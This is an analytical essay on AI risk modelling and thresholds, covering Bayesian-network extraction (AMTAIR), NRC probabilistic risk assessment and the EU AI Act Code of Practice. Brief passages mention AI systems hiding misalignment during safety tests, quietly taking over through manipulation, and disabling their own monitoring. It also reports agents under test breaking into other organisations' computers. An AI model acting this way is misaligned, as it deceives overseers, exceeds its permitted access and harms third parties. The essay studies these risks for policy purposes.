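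The MTAIR team hopes that a shared model will get opponents to discuss assumptions instead of defending positions, as a model of California's offshore oil platforms once did. But in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, neither the concerned forecasters nor the sceptics moved far towards the other side. Settling one of their most important short-term disagreements would be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts, roughly 20 percentage points, by about one point. A government can still use a map of disagreements to decide what to investigate, but one investigation is unlikely to produce agreement.

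Some people also disagree about whether the model uses the right steps. Participants in a workshop on the model pointed out that AI systems might take over quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, without first causing $1 trillion of damage. No setting of the slider for premise 4 represents that view well.

### Extracting a network from text

Building such a model by hand can take days or weeks, and few arguments about AI risk come with numbered premises. Meyer's (2025) thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents a prototype called AMTAIR that uses language models to turn a text into a Bayesian network.

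The language model first extracts only the structure. Given a short text saying that rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass in a garden, and that the owner usually leaves the sprinkler off in the rain, it identifies three variables and draws arrows from rain to both the sprinkler and the grass, and from the sprinkler to the grass. The software then lists every probability the network needs, and the language model takes each one from the text or estimates it if the text gives no figure. A person can check the structure before any numbers are added, and the numbers afterwards. This order makes sense because leaving out a variable is a different kind of mistake from setting a probability ten points too high.

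The language model has to do much more in the second step than in the first. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the eight combinations of those causes. The network that AMTAIR extracted from Carlsmith's report has 23 variables and 29 arrows, and filling it in meant answering more than 100 questions about probabilities. Carlsmith's main argument contains only six probabilities, so the language model guessed most of the numbers in the network.

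Some of the guesses depend on how the language model converts ordinary words into numbers. In the garden example, "usually don't" became a 1% chance that the sprinkler runs in the rain, though many readers would have said 10% or 20%. Where a number is missing, AMTAIR's rule is to assume as little as possible, which means 50% for a yes-or-no variable. Meyer describes this rule as conservative, but its effect depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. Three unknown steps at 50% give a combined probability of 12.5%, and six give 1.6%.

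### How well the extraction works

To test the approach, Meyer asked two people with experience in formal logic to extract networks by hand from a paper on how present-day AI might contribute to existential risk. They worked separately for four to six hours each. Their networks had almost identical structures, but some probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. AMTAIR processed the same paper in under two minutes.

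This is useful evidence that readers can agree on what an argument claims without agreeing on how strongly it claims it. It is little evidence of the software's accuracy, however, because it measures how consistent two people are. The thesis reports that the software found the main causal chain in Carlsmith's report and that its probabilities fell within the range of the human readings, but it gives no score for either. It mentions 70–80% structural accuracy as the level at which the tool might become useful, not as a measured result. Much of the validation chapter describes an ideal test. The thesis also does not test whether different extractions of one text would favour different policies, or whether such a network would help officials make better decisions.

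The published examples contain errors that a careful human check should have caught. In the extract from Carlsmith's network, the probability that humanity loses power is 20.8%, the probability of catastrophe if it does is 95%, and the overall probability of catastrophe is 5%, but the first two figures multiply to about 20%. The first figure should be 5.4%, the running product after premise 5. The 20.8% matches the running product after premise 3, so a correct number seems to have been assigned to the wrong variable. Similarly, the garden network's table lists a 32% chance of wet grass and a 45% chance that the sprinkler is running, but its other figures imply roughly the reverse. Neither mistake discredits the idea, but both are in the demonstration cases, which presumably received the most attention.

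### Seeing a variable and setting it

A network can help compare policies because a user can set one variable, as a policy would, and recompute everything that depends on it. Setting a variable is different from learning its value. In the garden network, it rains on 20% of days, and the sprinkler runs on 40% of dry days and 1% of rainy ones. The grass is wet 80% of the time with rain alone, 90% with the sprinkler alone, and 1% with neither.

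If a neighbour sees that the sprinkler is off, the chance of rain rises from 20% to 29%, because rain is a common reason for leaving it off. The chance of wet grass is then 24%. But if the neighbour switches the sprinkler off every day, its being off is not evidence about the weather, so the chance of rain stays at 20% and the chance of wet grass is 17% (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.01). To calculate the effect of setting a variable, the user deletes the arrows that point into it, fixes its value and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. AMTAIR relies on the mathematics that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for this.

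Confusing seeing a variable's value with setting it could badly distort AI policy. Suppose that developers who volunteer for outside audits have fewer accidents. The difference may be due partly to the audits and partly to the kind of developer that volunteers. A law that makes audits compulsory would bring only the reduction due to the audits, because it wouldn't make a reckless developer careful. In a simple chain, where each step depends only on the one before, seeing and setting have the same effect on later steps. The distinction matters once two variables share a cause, which is a good reason to build a network rather than a chain.

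### Two policies in Carlsmith's chain

Most policies change a variable's probability rather than fix its value. Suppose a government requires safety tests before release, and this halves the probability of premise 4, from 65% to 32.5%. The overall probability falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, halving any other premise's probability would have the same effect. The choice between such policies then depends on their costs and other effects.

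The same tests might also make premise 5 more likely. Misaligned systems that pass a test will tend to be the ones best at hiding what they would do, so the remaining failures will be harder to contain. The public will also see fewer small accidents, and Carlsmith expects such accidents to prompt recalls, laws and international agreements. If premise 5 rises from 40% to 60%, the total is 3.9%, and half of the benefit is lost. If it rises to 80%, all of it is lost. Only premises 3 and 5 are low enough to double, so only a side effect on one of them could cancel a halving on its own.

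These percentages are invented, but they show what the calculation can contribute. AMTAIR's own example contributes less. It assumes that compulsory certification would cut the probability of deploying a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%, and concludes that existential risk would fall from about 5% to about 1.2%. The 70% isn't one of Carlsmith's six figures, and the estimate of certification's effect is based on unnamed regulations in other fields. Nothing else in the example changes, so the risk falls by roughly three quarters only because the example assumes that the probability of deployment does.

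More ambitiously, Meyer suggests that institutions could extract networks from several experts' writings, run the same policy through all of them and favour policies that reduce risk in every one. A policy that helps in one expert's network and does harm in another's would point to a question worth researching before anyone legislates. Officials, researchers and strategists could also use one network at different levels of detail, and prediction markets could keep its probabilities up to date. Comparing experts seems the most valuable of these uses, because nobody has to decide whose numbers are right. However, each network must represent its expert fairly, and the thesis has tested this least. The link to markets has been designed but not yet built, and a market question such as whether general AI will exist by 2030 doesn't neatly match Carlsmith's first premise.

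### Feedback between actors

Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, which is a serious handicap for modelling these arguments. AMTAIR instructs its language model to look for feedback in a text and then write it down without loops. Yet Carlsmith expects accidents to change laws, laws to change incentives, and competition to push cautious developers into taking risks. He considers such scenarios difficult to analyse in detail because they involve so many actors and feedback loops.

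In an invented case, a certification rule applies to only one of two developers. The rule cuts that developer's yearly chance of releasing a dangerous system from 20% to 10%. The other developer's chance is 10%, so the chance of at least one release falls from 28% to 19%. A year later, the unregulated developer sees an opening and hurries, which raises its own chance to 15%. The combined chance rises to 23.5%, erasing half of the rule's benefit. A network that covers only the first year would overstate that benefit.

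One way to include the response is to give each variable a date. The rule in 2027 affects the rival's haste in 2028, which affects the regulated developer in 2029, and no arrow points to an earlier year. But this makes the network much larger: five yearly copies of the Carlsmith network would have 115 variables, and Meyer expects exact calculation to become impractical beyond 30 or 40. Random sampling can handle more variables but is less precise. Estimating the probabilities is a bigger problem, because each yes-or-no variable that also depends on its own value a year earlier needs twice as many, and the original network already needed more than 100.

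An agent-based model simulates each developer and government separately instead of using a network. Each follows rules, such as releasing a system early if a rival is close behind, and feedback arises as they react to one another over thousands of runs. But the modeller has to write these rules with little evidence about how companies or states would behave in such a race. It is also harder to trace a result to the assumption that produced it, although making this possible was one of the main reasons for building a formal model.

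An easier check is to calculate how strong the response would have to be to cancel the policy's benefit. In the invented case, the unregulated developer would have to double its chance of a dangerous release, from 10% to 20%. Specialists may be able to judge whether that is plausible even if they can't predict the whole race.

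## How an estimate becomes a decision: nuclear regulation and risk thresholds for AI

A model can estimate how much a certification rule would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has worked on this problem for half a century. When an operator asks to change how a plant runs, the NRC considers the results of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) alongside other evidence. It did not have a written procedure for using such results until more than twenty years after the first large study of reactor risk.

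### From a study to a procedure

American regulators once argued that physical barriers would contain the radiation from even the worst reactor accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that severe accidents were very unlikely, which required probabilities. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, believed he could calculate them by combining component failure rates along a huge number of accident paths. Stephen Hanauer, a government adviser, agreed to the idea but asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

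The study, WASH-1400, came out in 1975 to fierce criticism. It had incomplete data, flawed calculations and little peer review, and it made unsound comparisons between reactor accidents and other dangers. In 1977 the NRC set up a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the committee's 1978 report praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". It also objected that the executive summary presented very low accident probabilities in a soothing tone and ignored their uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings, withdrew part of its support for the study and told its staff to use PRA with caution. One senior official later recalled a "chilling effect" on the staff.

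Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failures and human errors made one another worse. Touzet and colleagues note that traditional safety analysis had struggled to predict accidents of this kind, whereas PRA was well suited to them. WASH-1400 had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on. The accident therefore supported the study's account of how reactors fail. It was much weaker evidence about how likely accidents are, because a single accident is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

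In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals, which define an acceptable risk as 0.1% of the other risks the public faces. For example, if other accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, a plant could add no more than one death per two million people. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for more use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement the existing engineering rules. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (1998), it told operators how to support a request with risk estimates.

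The NRC already had fault trees and event trees in 1975, but it had no agreed level of acceptable risk until 1986 and no general policy on what the estimates were for until 1995. The method's reputation also had to recover. According to the publisher's summary of Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, the experts who developed these tools wanted to use them both for regulation and to persuade the public that nuclear power was safe. The wish to reassure seems to have weakened the description of the evidence in the summary of WASH-1400.

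### The rule for changing a reactor

A nuclear plant's operator needs approval from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change the terms of the plant's licence, for instance to test a pump less often. If the operator supports the request with a probabilistic risk assessment, the NRC looks at the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. The NRC's guide for these requests, revised in 2018, sorts them by how much they would raise this frequency.

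| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
| --- | --- |
| None (a clear decrease) | The request passes this part of the review |
| Less than 1 in a million | The NRC considers it, usually without asking for the plant's total |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | The NRC considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC does not normally consider it |

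A second set of limits, each ten times lower, covers accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early on. A request must meet both sets.

Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 3 in 100,000 and testing the pump less often would add 4 in a million. The increase falls in the middle band and the total stays well below 1 in 10,000, so the NRC would consider the request. It would not consider the same request from a plant whose total was already 1.2 in 10,000.

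To be approved, the change must also comply with existing regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption. It must preserve sufficient safety margins and "defence in depth", meaning several independent layers of protection, and the operator must monitor its effects. If the pump were the only backup for a cooling system, the NRC could refuse the request even though the calculated increase was small. This protects the public if the PRA has left out the failure that would make the backup necessary.

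The procedure is the standard example of a risk-informed decision. In a risk-based decision, the table alone would determine the outcome. The NRC describes the guide's boundaries as indicative and reviews a request more closely as the result approaches one of them. The 1997 draft was stricter, because it prohibited increases in risk that would cause the plant to exceed the safety goals. The 2018 version requires only that increases be consistent with the intent of the goals. In Guide 1.174, at least, the figure of 1 in 10,000 is a guideline for judging proposed changes, but advocates of AI thresholds sometimes cite it as a firm requirement. Behrens and Özcan, for example, write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must demonstrate a core damage frequency below that figure.

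Only the NRC may use this flexibility. Operators can approve some changes themselves, but if a result is above the guideline, they have to submit the change to the NRC with further information. AI developers mostly approve their own releases, so the nuclear precedent suggests that a developer's own risk threshold should be a hard limit, with exceptions granted only by someone outside the company.

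The guide also covers uncertainty that a probability distribution can't represent. Analysts may disagree about how to model an event, or the PRA may leave something out. The operator therefore has to try reasonable alternative assumptions and show that the result generally stays in the same band. Some influences on risk can't be calculated, and the guide gives the quality of a plant's management as an example. The more a decision relies on the PRA, the better the PRA has to be. An operator with a weaker PRA can still propose a smaller change, introduce the change in stages or add a safeguard to compensate. An AI developer could similarly release a system to a few hundred vetted users before offering it to everyone.

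Small increases in risk can accumulate. Ten changes that each add 0.9 in a million would all fall in the lowest band, but together they would add 9 in a million, near the top of the middle band. The NRC therefore tracks the cumulative effect of changes. AI developers replace their systems every few months, so a rule that compared each system only with the one before it could let the total risk rise indefinitely.

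The NRC considered a more permissive rule that would have let operators drop any safeguard that was not needed for adequate protection and did little to reduce risk. It decided to allow only small increases in risk because PRA results are uncertain and new safety problems kept emerging, even in a mature industry. Both reasons apply more strongly to AI.

### Which number has to meet the limit

A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is incomplete, because an uncertain estimate is a range of values and the rule has to say which of them counts. Suppose an analyst's best guess, the median, is 5 in 100,000, and the 95th percentile is ten times higher. Analysts often describe estimates like this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm,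 σ, is

σ = ln(10) / 1.645 ≈ 1.40

and the mean is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 0.00005 × 2.66 ≈ 0.00013

The median is well below the limit, but the mean, at about 1.3 in 10,000, is above it, and the 95th percentile, at 5 in 10,000, is five times the limit. An operator could truthfully claim that the frequency is probably below the limit, since the chance that it is higher is only about 31%, while a critic could truthfully reply that the expected frequency is above it.

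The NRC compares the mean with its guidelines. The main argument for using the mean is that it determines the expected number of accidents. With 100 reactors like this one, the mean implies a core damage accident every 75 years on average, while the median would imply one every 200 years. An analyst can also add the mean risks from fires, floods and earthquakes to get the mean for the whole plant, whereas adding medians would usually give the wrong total.

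A median rule would also create a bad incentive. Greater uncertainty can lower the median, as it did in the MTAIR model, so a developer could meet the limit by becoming less certain. A mean rule instead rewards research that reduces uncertainty. In the reactor example, if further tests brought the 95th percentile down to three times the median, the mean would fall to about 0.6 in 10,000 and meet the limit, even with the median unchanged.

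A few very high estimates can pull up the mean, as they did for SaferAI's ransomware panel, and this matters more for AI than for reactors. A regulator could exclude the outliers, but it would have to decide in advance whose judgement to trust. A 95th-percentile rule is even stricter than one based on the mean in the reactor example, and nearly every system might fail it where specialists disagree by a factor of ten or more.

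Koessler and colleagues describe the underlying choice as one between two errors, stopping a safe system and releasing an unsafe one. They suggest that a regulator more worried about unsafe releases should set a lower limit. Choosing a high percentile of the risk estimate has a similar effect, but it is strictest for the least certain estimates, whereas a lower limit is equally strict for all of them. Anyone setting an AI threshold that caps the added probability of an attack at a given number of percentage points still needs to specify which statistic the cap applies to.

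Even the mean is easy to miscalculate. Suppose an accident requires two identical valves to fail, and analysts don't know whether valves of this type fail 1% or 3% of the time. Both valves share the same unknown rate, so the mean probability that both fail is the average of 0.01% (1% times 1%) and 0.09% (3% times 3%), which is 0.05%. Multiplying the average rate of 2% by itself gives 0.04%, which is too low. In its guide, the NRC tells analysts to account for this. A developer who relied on two monitoring systems built on the same language model would face the same problem, probably with a larger error, because the two monitors might also fail on the same inputs.

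### From a risk limit to a capability limit

The NRC's safety goals concern deaths, but operators rarely have to calculate deaths under Guide 1.174. Instead, they calculate core damage frequency as a proxy for the risk of fatal cancers, and the frequency of large early releases as a proxy for the risk of early deaths. Koessler and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI. A regulator or developer would first set a limit on harm. A risk model would then show the level of capability at which a system would exceed that limit, and the capability threshold would be set below that level.

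Suppose the limit on the added probability of a billion-dollar cyberattack is 0.1 percentage points a year. A risk model estimates that an AI system able to do work that takes a skilled hacker a day would add 0.08 points, and that one able to do a week's work would add 0.4. (These figures are invented.) The developer could set its capability threshold at a day's work and require safeguards above it. For a system that can do a week's work, the safeguards would have to prevent three quarters of the added risk. The developer would then only need to test its system's capabilities from day to day, and could rerun the risk model when new evidence arrived.

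The nuclear stand-ins for risk have much better support than the AI ones. Engineers can calculate what happens to a reactor core when cooling fails, and can model how far a release would spread. Linking a hacking benchmark to a billion-dollar loss depends on expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and recommend that risk estimates inform capability thresholds without determining them. A developer might keep a threshold unchanged despite a high estimate if it had good reason to distrust the estimate, or if the capability was very beneficial. The second exception could let developers set aside most high estimates unless somebody else judges the benefit.

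They also see a direct role for risk thresholds. If an estimate exceeded one, the developer might have to commission more tests from outsiders, or inform its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. Since nobody fully trusts these estimates, it seems sensible to use them to change who makes the decision or how much evidence they have.

A company that sees the estimate first can persuade itself that whatever level it finds is acceptable. Setting the limit in advance guards against this, but it also gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy Koessler and colleagues suggest is to have a different assessor estimate each step of an attack, so that nobody can steer the total. They don't discuss the drawback that assessors who see only one step can't easily judge how it depends on the others, which brings back the independence problem.

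Regulators would have to check the risk estimates and perhaps make their own. Developers know what their systems can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and weak points in society, so neither can build a good model of misuse alone.

A usable threshold also has to define which risks it covers and over what period. For rocket launches, American regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. If an AI developer could divide its risks into narrower categories, each with its own limit of 30 in a million, it would be allowed more risk overall. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would suit the business year, but a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so a one-year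 limit might exclude it.

The baseline is the hardest term to define. A developer could measure the risk its system adds to a world without AI, or to a world that already contains its competitors' systems. The second figure will usually be much smaller. If every developer also includes in its baseline the systems it expects its rivals to release, each can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own. A regulator could avoid this by setting a limit for the whole industry, but it would then need a way to divide the permitted risk among companies.

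### Prohibitions and tiers

Touzet and colleagues compared risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements. A reactor's designers must show that emergency cooling will prevent core damage after a major loss of coolant, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of takeoff. Designs must pass these tests however unlikely the event is.

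The US Navy goes furthest, refusing to accept probabilistic estimates as grounds for certifying that a submarine is safe from flooding, because nobody can verify them. It requires measurements and test records instead. But researchers have used probabilistic methods to assess risks from new submarine technology with no track record, such as fires from lithium-ion batteries. AI also lacks a track record, which makes probabilistic estimates more necessary but harder to check.

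For AI, Touzet and colleagues propose probabilistic limits for most risks. For the gravest risks, they say the probability must be zero and propose absolute guarantees. They concede that no current AI system could provide such a guarantee. Developers can't list every accident a general-purpose system might cause, the system may find ways around a safety rule, and nobody can safely test a real loss of control. They therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved mathematically.

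The comparison with other industries supports a weaker requirement than zero probability of loss of control. The cooling test shows that a reactor would survive a specified accident under specified conditions. It doesn't show that the probability of a meltdown is zero, and the NRC assumes in its guidelines that it isn't. If a regulator demanded zero probability of loss of control today, it would in effect ban advanced AI until the research succeeded. Some people would welcome that, but they should argue for it openly as a ban. A regulator could instead require a developer to show that it can shut down a system within a set time even when the main monitoring system has failed. This would be closer to the cooling test, and a developer could pass or fail it now.

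Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, propose a more gradual scheme that came out of a meeting of experts at the University of Oxford. They would sort AI systems by expected harm into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and fix the response to each tier in advance. In their illustration, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might both be unacceptable. A developer would classify a system repeatedly, from before training until after release, and would not deploy it if safeguards could not reduce its risk to an acceptable level.

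Nuclear regulation in the UK already uses a similar approach. A plant that exposes a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. If a safeguard would prevent $2 million of expected harm, an operator would probably have to install it at a cost of $3 million, but not at $100 million. Critics find the principle vague, and it sets no exact point where the duty ends, but it keeps companies from treating the upper limit as a target.

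Under the Oxford scheme, developers would define risk tiers with written scenarios where numerical estimates are too uncertain, and with capabilities where scenarios don't work either. Cybercrime suits the numerical approach best, because small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones and existing incident-reporting systems will record many of them. The approach is least suited to loss of control. Caputo and colleagues suggest setting a lower tier at the partial occurrence of a harmful scenario and the highest tier at its full occurrence. For an irreversible harm, this could leave too little time to act, so the lower tiers would need to rest on early signs, such as a system disabling its own monitoring during a test.

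They also point out that the public bears the combined risk from all developers. Five companies that each stayed within a limit of 1 in 10,000 could together create a risk of almost 5 in 10,000, and more if their systems interacted in harmful ways. Common tiers would at least let a government add up the estimates.

### Whether AI thresholds weaken existing standards

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of critical systems, argues that AI risk thresholds weaken established safety standards. The clearest case is when a company installs an AI system in a product that already has to meet such a standard. An AI developer's threshold for how much its system may help cybercriminals has no bearing on whether the system could meet the one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft failures, but a buyer might still take "below the risk threshold" to mean "safe".

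The levels themselves could also drift. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries in which the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million a year down to one in 100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimated that certain AI abilities would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a major epidemic. That is 12,000 times the loosest limit in the survey, for a harm at least 100 times larger. The comparison is rough, because the limits apply to particular industries in particular countries and the forecast covers AI use worldwide. Still, if the experts are even roughly right, a regulator that copied the usual limits would have to block systems with those abilities unless safeguards removed nearly all of the added risk. Developers would press for a much looser limit, and other industries might then ask why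 they should meet a stricter one.

Nuclear history gives the objection some support, because risk estimates can justify removing safeguards as easily as adding them. The 1995 policy statement named reducing "unnecessary conservatism" in existing rules as one use of PRA, and Guide 1.174 exists largely because operators wanted permission to make changes.

The best reply is that the proposed thresholds mostly concern harms for which no standard exists. For example, no aviation or medical rule limits how much a chatbot may help someone make a biological weapon. Developers already accept some risk, and refusing to state a number would only hide it. Koessler and colleagues also say thresholds should not be the only test of whether a risk is acceptable.

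This reply doesn't cover AI systems in aircraft, hospitals or power stations, but the first principle of Guide 1.174 suggests how to protect standards there. A change must comply with current regulations whatever the PRA shows, unless the operator openly requests an exemption. An AI law could likewise require companies to meet existing safety standards even if they meet an AI risk threshold. Khlaaf's objection would then apply mainly to thresholds without such a requirement and to those that developers set themselves.

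### Who decides what is tolerable

Two people can agree on the fact that a system adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster and still disagree about whether to release it, because that decision depends on their values. Paté-Cornell argues that analysts should keep the decision maker's preferences out of the estimate and leave them for the decision about what to do. Otherwise, an official who reads "the risk is low" cannot know whether the analyst found a small probability or considered a large one acceptable.

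Estimating a risk can never be fully separated from deciding how much risk to accept. Before any expert makes an estimate, somebody has to choose which harms to count, over what period and against which baseline, and each of these choices can raise or lower the result. Choosing between the mean and the median is also partly a value judgement. The body that sets the limit should therefore make these choices before the analysts begin, so that a developer can't quietly relax the limit by redefining the risk it applies to.

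Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to prove that they meet it. AI developers have largely done both themselves. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of level an important political question that governments have left to companies by not regulating. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to make that choice, though they encourage companies to experiment in the meantime. Their position seems right because a developer receives much of the profit from a release, while most of the risk falls on strangers who can't vote out its board.

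Regulators have no neutral formula either. They can compare a risk with those people already take, such as driving, but drivers choose to drive and get the benefit themselves. They can also copy other industries, which is apparently how many regulators settled on the same limit of one in a million a year for the death of an individual. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For 1,000 deaths, a yearly probability is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, but above one in a billion under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The activities differ, but it is hard to believe that they differ enough to justify a factor of 100,000.

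The remaining approach is to weigh costs and benefits. Shipping regulators divided airline revenues by aviation deaths to estimate how much benefit society expects in return for each death, then applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because a scientific discovery made with AI may be worth far more to society than it earns the developer. The NRC had an easier comparison when it developed its safety goals because coal was the obvious alternative for generating electricity, whereas AI has no single comparable alternative.

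A public process can make the choice of threshold visible and open to challenge, although it can't determine the correct number. The NRC consulted the public on its safety goals. American rules for oil and gas facilities set stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, which shows that a threshold can reflect fairness as well as total harm. Deciding which people to include in a risk estimate is harder for AI than for nuclear plants. Under a 1983 version of the nuclear goals, individual risk covered people within one mile of a plant, and societal risk covered people within 50 miles. A widely available AI system has no such radius, so a regulator that set a limit for its own country's developers would also be deciding how much risk people in other countries must bear.

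## What AI laws and regulators require, and where a model would fit

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI systems to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but developers still decide how much risk is acceptable. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. When a company signs the Code, the European Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether the company follows it. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for checking this.

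The Code's chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights.

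### Modelling and estimating a risk

Signatories first write scenarios for each risk, in an "appropriate" number and level of detail. Under Measure 3.3 they then model the risk, using those scenarios, tests of the system, and evidence from sources such as incident records, forecasts and expert panels. The glossary of the Safety and Security chapter defines this modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. The definition includes no reference to probability, so a fault tree without numbers would seem to qualify.

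Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. They can express the estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format, and it can be purely qualitative. The Code's examples include a single word such as "moderate", "unlikely" paired with "high" impact, and a range of percentages paired with a range of losses in euros. None of the examples specifies a time period, which matters because a 2% risk each year amounts to an 18% risk over a decade.

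A developer that writes "moderate" has met the format requirement but may not have met the method requirement. Both measures call for methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. It defines best practice as whatever developers of these systems accept as best. These definitions give little guidance on risk modelling, where participants in a workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues did not agree on what the state of the art is. One developer could argue that a careful written scenario is as good as any available method. The AI Office could reply that SaferAI has published a more advanced one, and the developer could answer that SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

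METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI systems, drafted an example frontier safety framework based mainly on the Code, but wrote that it did not believe the example was state-of-the-art. The AI Office could settle part of the question without rewriting the Code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance. For example, it could specify in guidance that an estimate of cyber risk needs a numerical range and a time period. Signatories must also justify their choice of method if the Office asks, so the Office could compare several developers' answers before deciding what to require.

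### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Under Commitment 4, signatories define tiers for each of the four named risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the system can do, and the system must not yet have reached at least one of them. Developers may include risk estimates in the definition of a tier but don't have to, so a framework could consist entirely of capability thresholds. But when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must consider the results of its risk analysis, including the risk estimate. The Code doesn't specify how much weight to give the estimate. The decision is therefore risk-informed in the nuclear sense, except that an AI developer writes its own bands, whereas the NRC publishes the ones it uses.

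Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare between companies. She proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Developers would have to disclose these choices but could still make them as they liked. A formal risk model would reveal some of them anyway, because nobody can fill in "harm per success" without deciding whose losses count. But a developer could fill in every factor without explaining why it stopped testing when it did.

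The decision must also include a safety margin that allows for tests that failed to bring out a system's full abilities and for safeguards that users might get around. Under the Safety and Security chapter, the margin should also cover the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer can only account for this properly if its past assessments were specific enough to check against what happened.

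The Code requires one kind of estimate that can soon be checked. For each risk with tiers, a developer must estimate when it will have a system that exceeds the highest tier any of its systems has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, must state its assumptions, and may draw on joint forecasts with other developers. Suppose a company gives a 70% chance that it will pass the next tier within 12 months. A year later, everyone with access to the forecast will know whether it did. One result proves little, but the AI Office will receive such forecasts from several companies for several risks, and could learn within a few years which companies tend to misjudge their own progress. This wouldn't show whether their estimates of harm are accurate, since a company can predict its benchmark scores well and still know little about how criminals behave.

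A developer can do without independent outside evaluators if its system is "similarly safe" to one already assessed. A system counts as similarly safe if it scores no higher than the earlier one on suitable benchmarks, and if the developer foresees no materially different scenario and knows of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk, and each newly assessed system can apparently serve as the reference for the next. Small increases in risk could therefore accumulate, as they can with changes to a reactor. A developer could use a risk model to compare every new system with the first one in the series.

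Competition can also loosen the standard. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses for cases where a developer considers going further because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. In July 2026 the AI Office told the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that it chairs, to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. This guidance limits when developers can use the clauses, but it doesn't set a fixed baseline for judging marginal risk. At the same meeting, the Office explained how data on how people use a released system can contribute to risk assessments. Such data could show how often each kind of harmful request occurs.

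### What the AI Office has asked for

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers over the summer, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

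According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of systems after release. Its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced systems. The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned training data and copyright. Risk estimates are not among the listed subjects, although outside evaluations and monitoring provide some of the inputs to an estimate. The Office seems to have started with how companies test and guard their systems, which is easier to check than their reasons for calling a risk acceptable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Office's enforcement.

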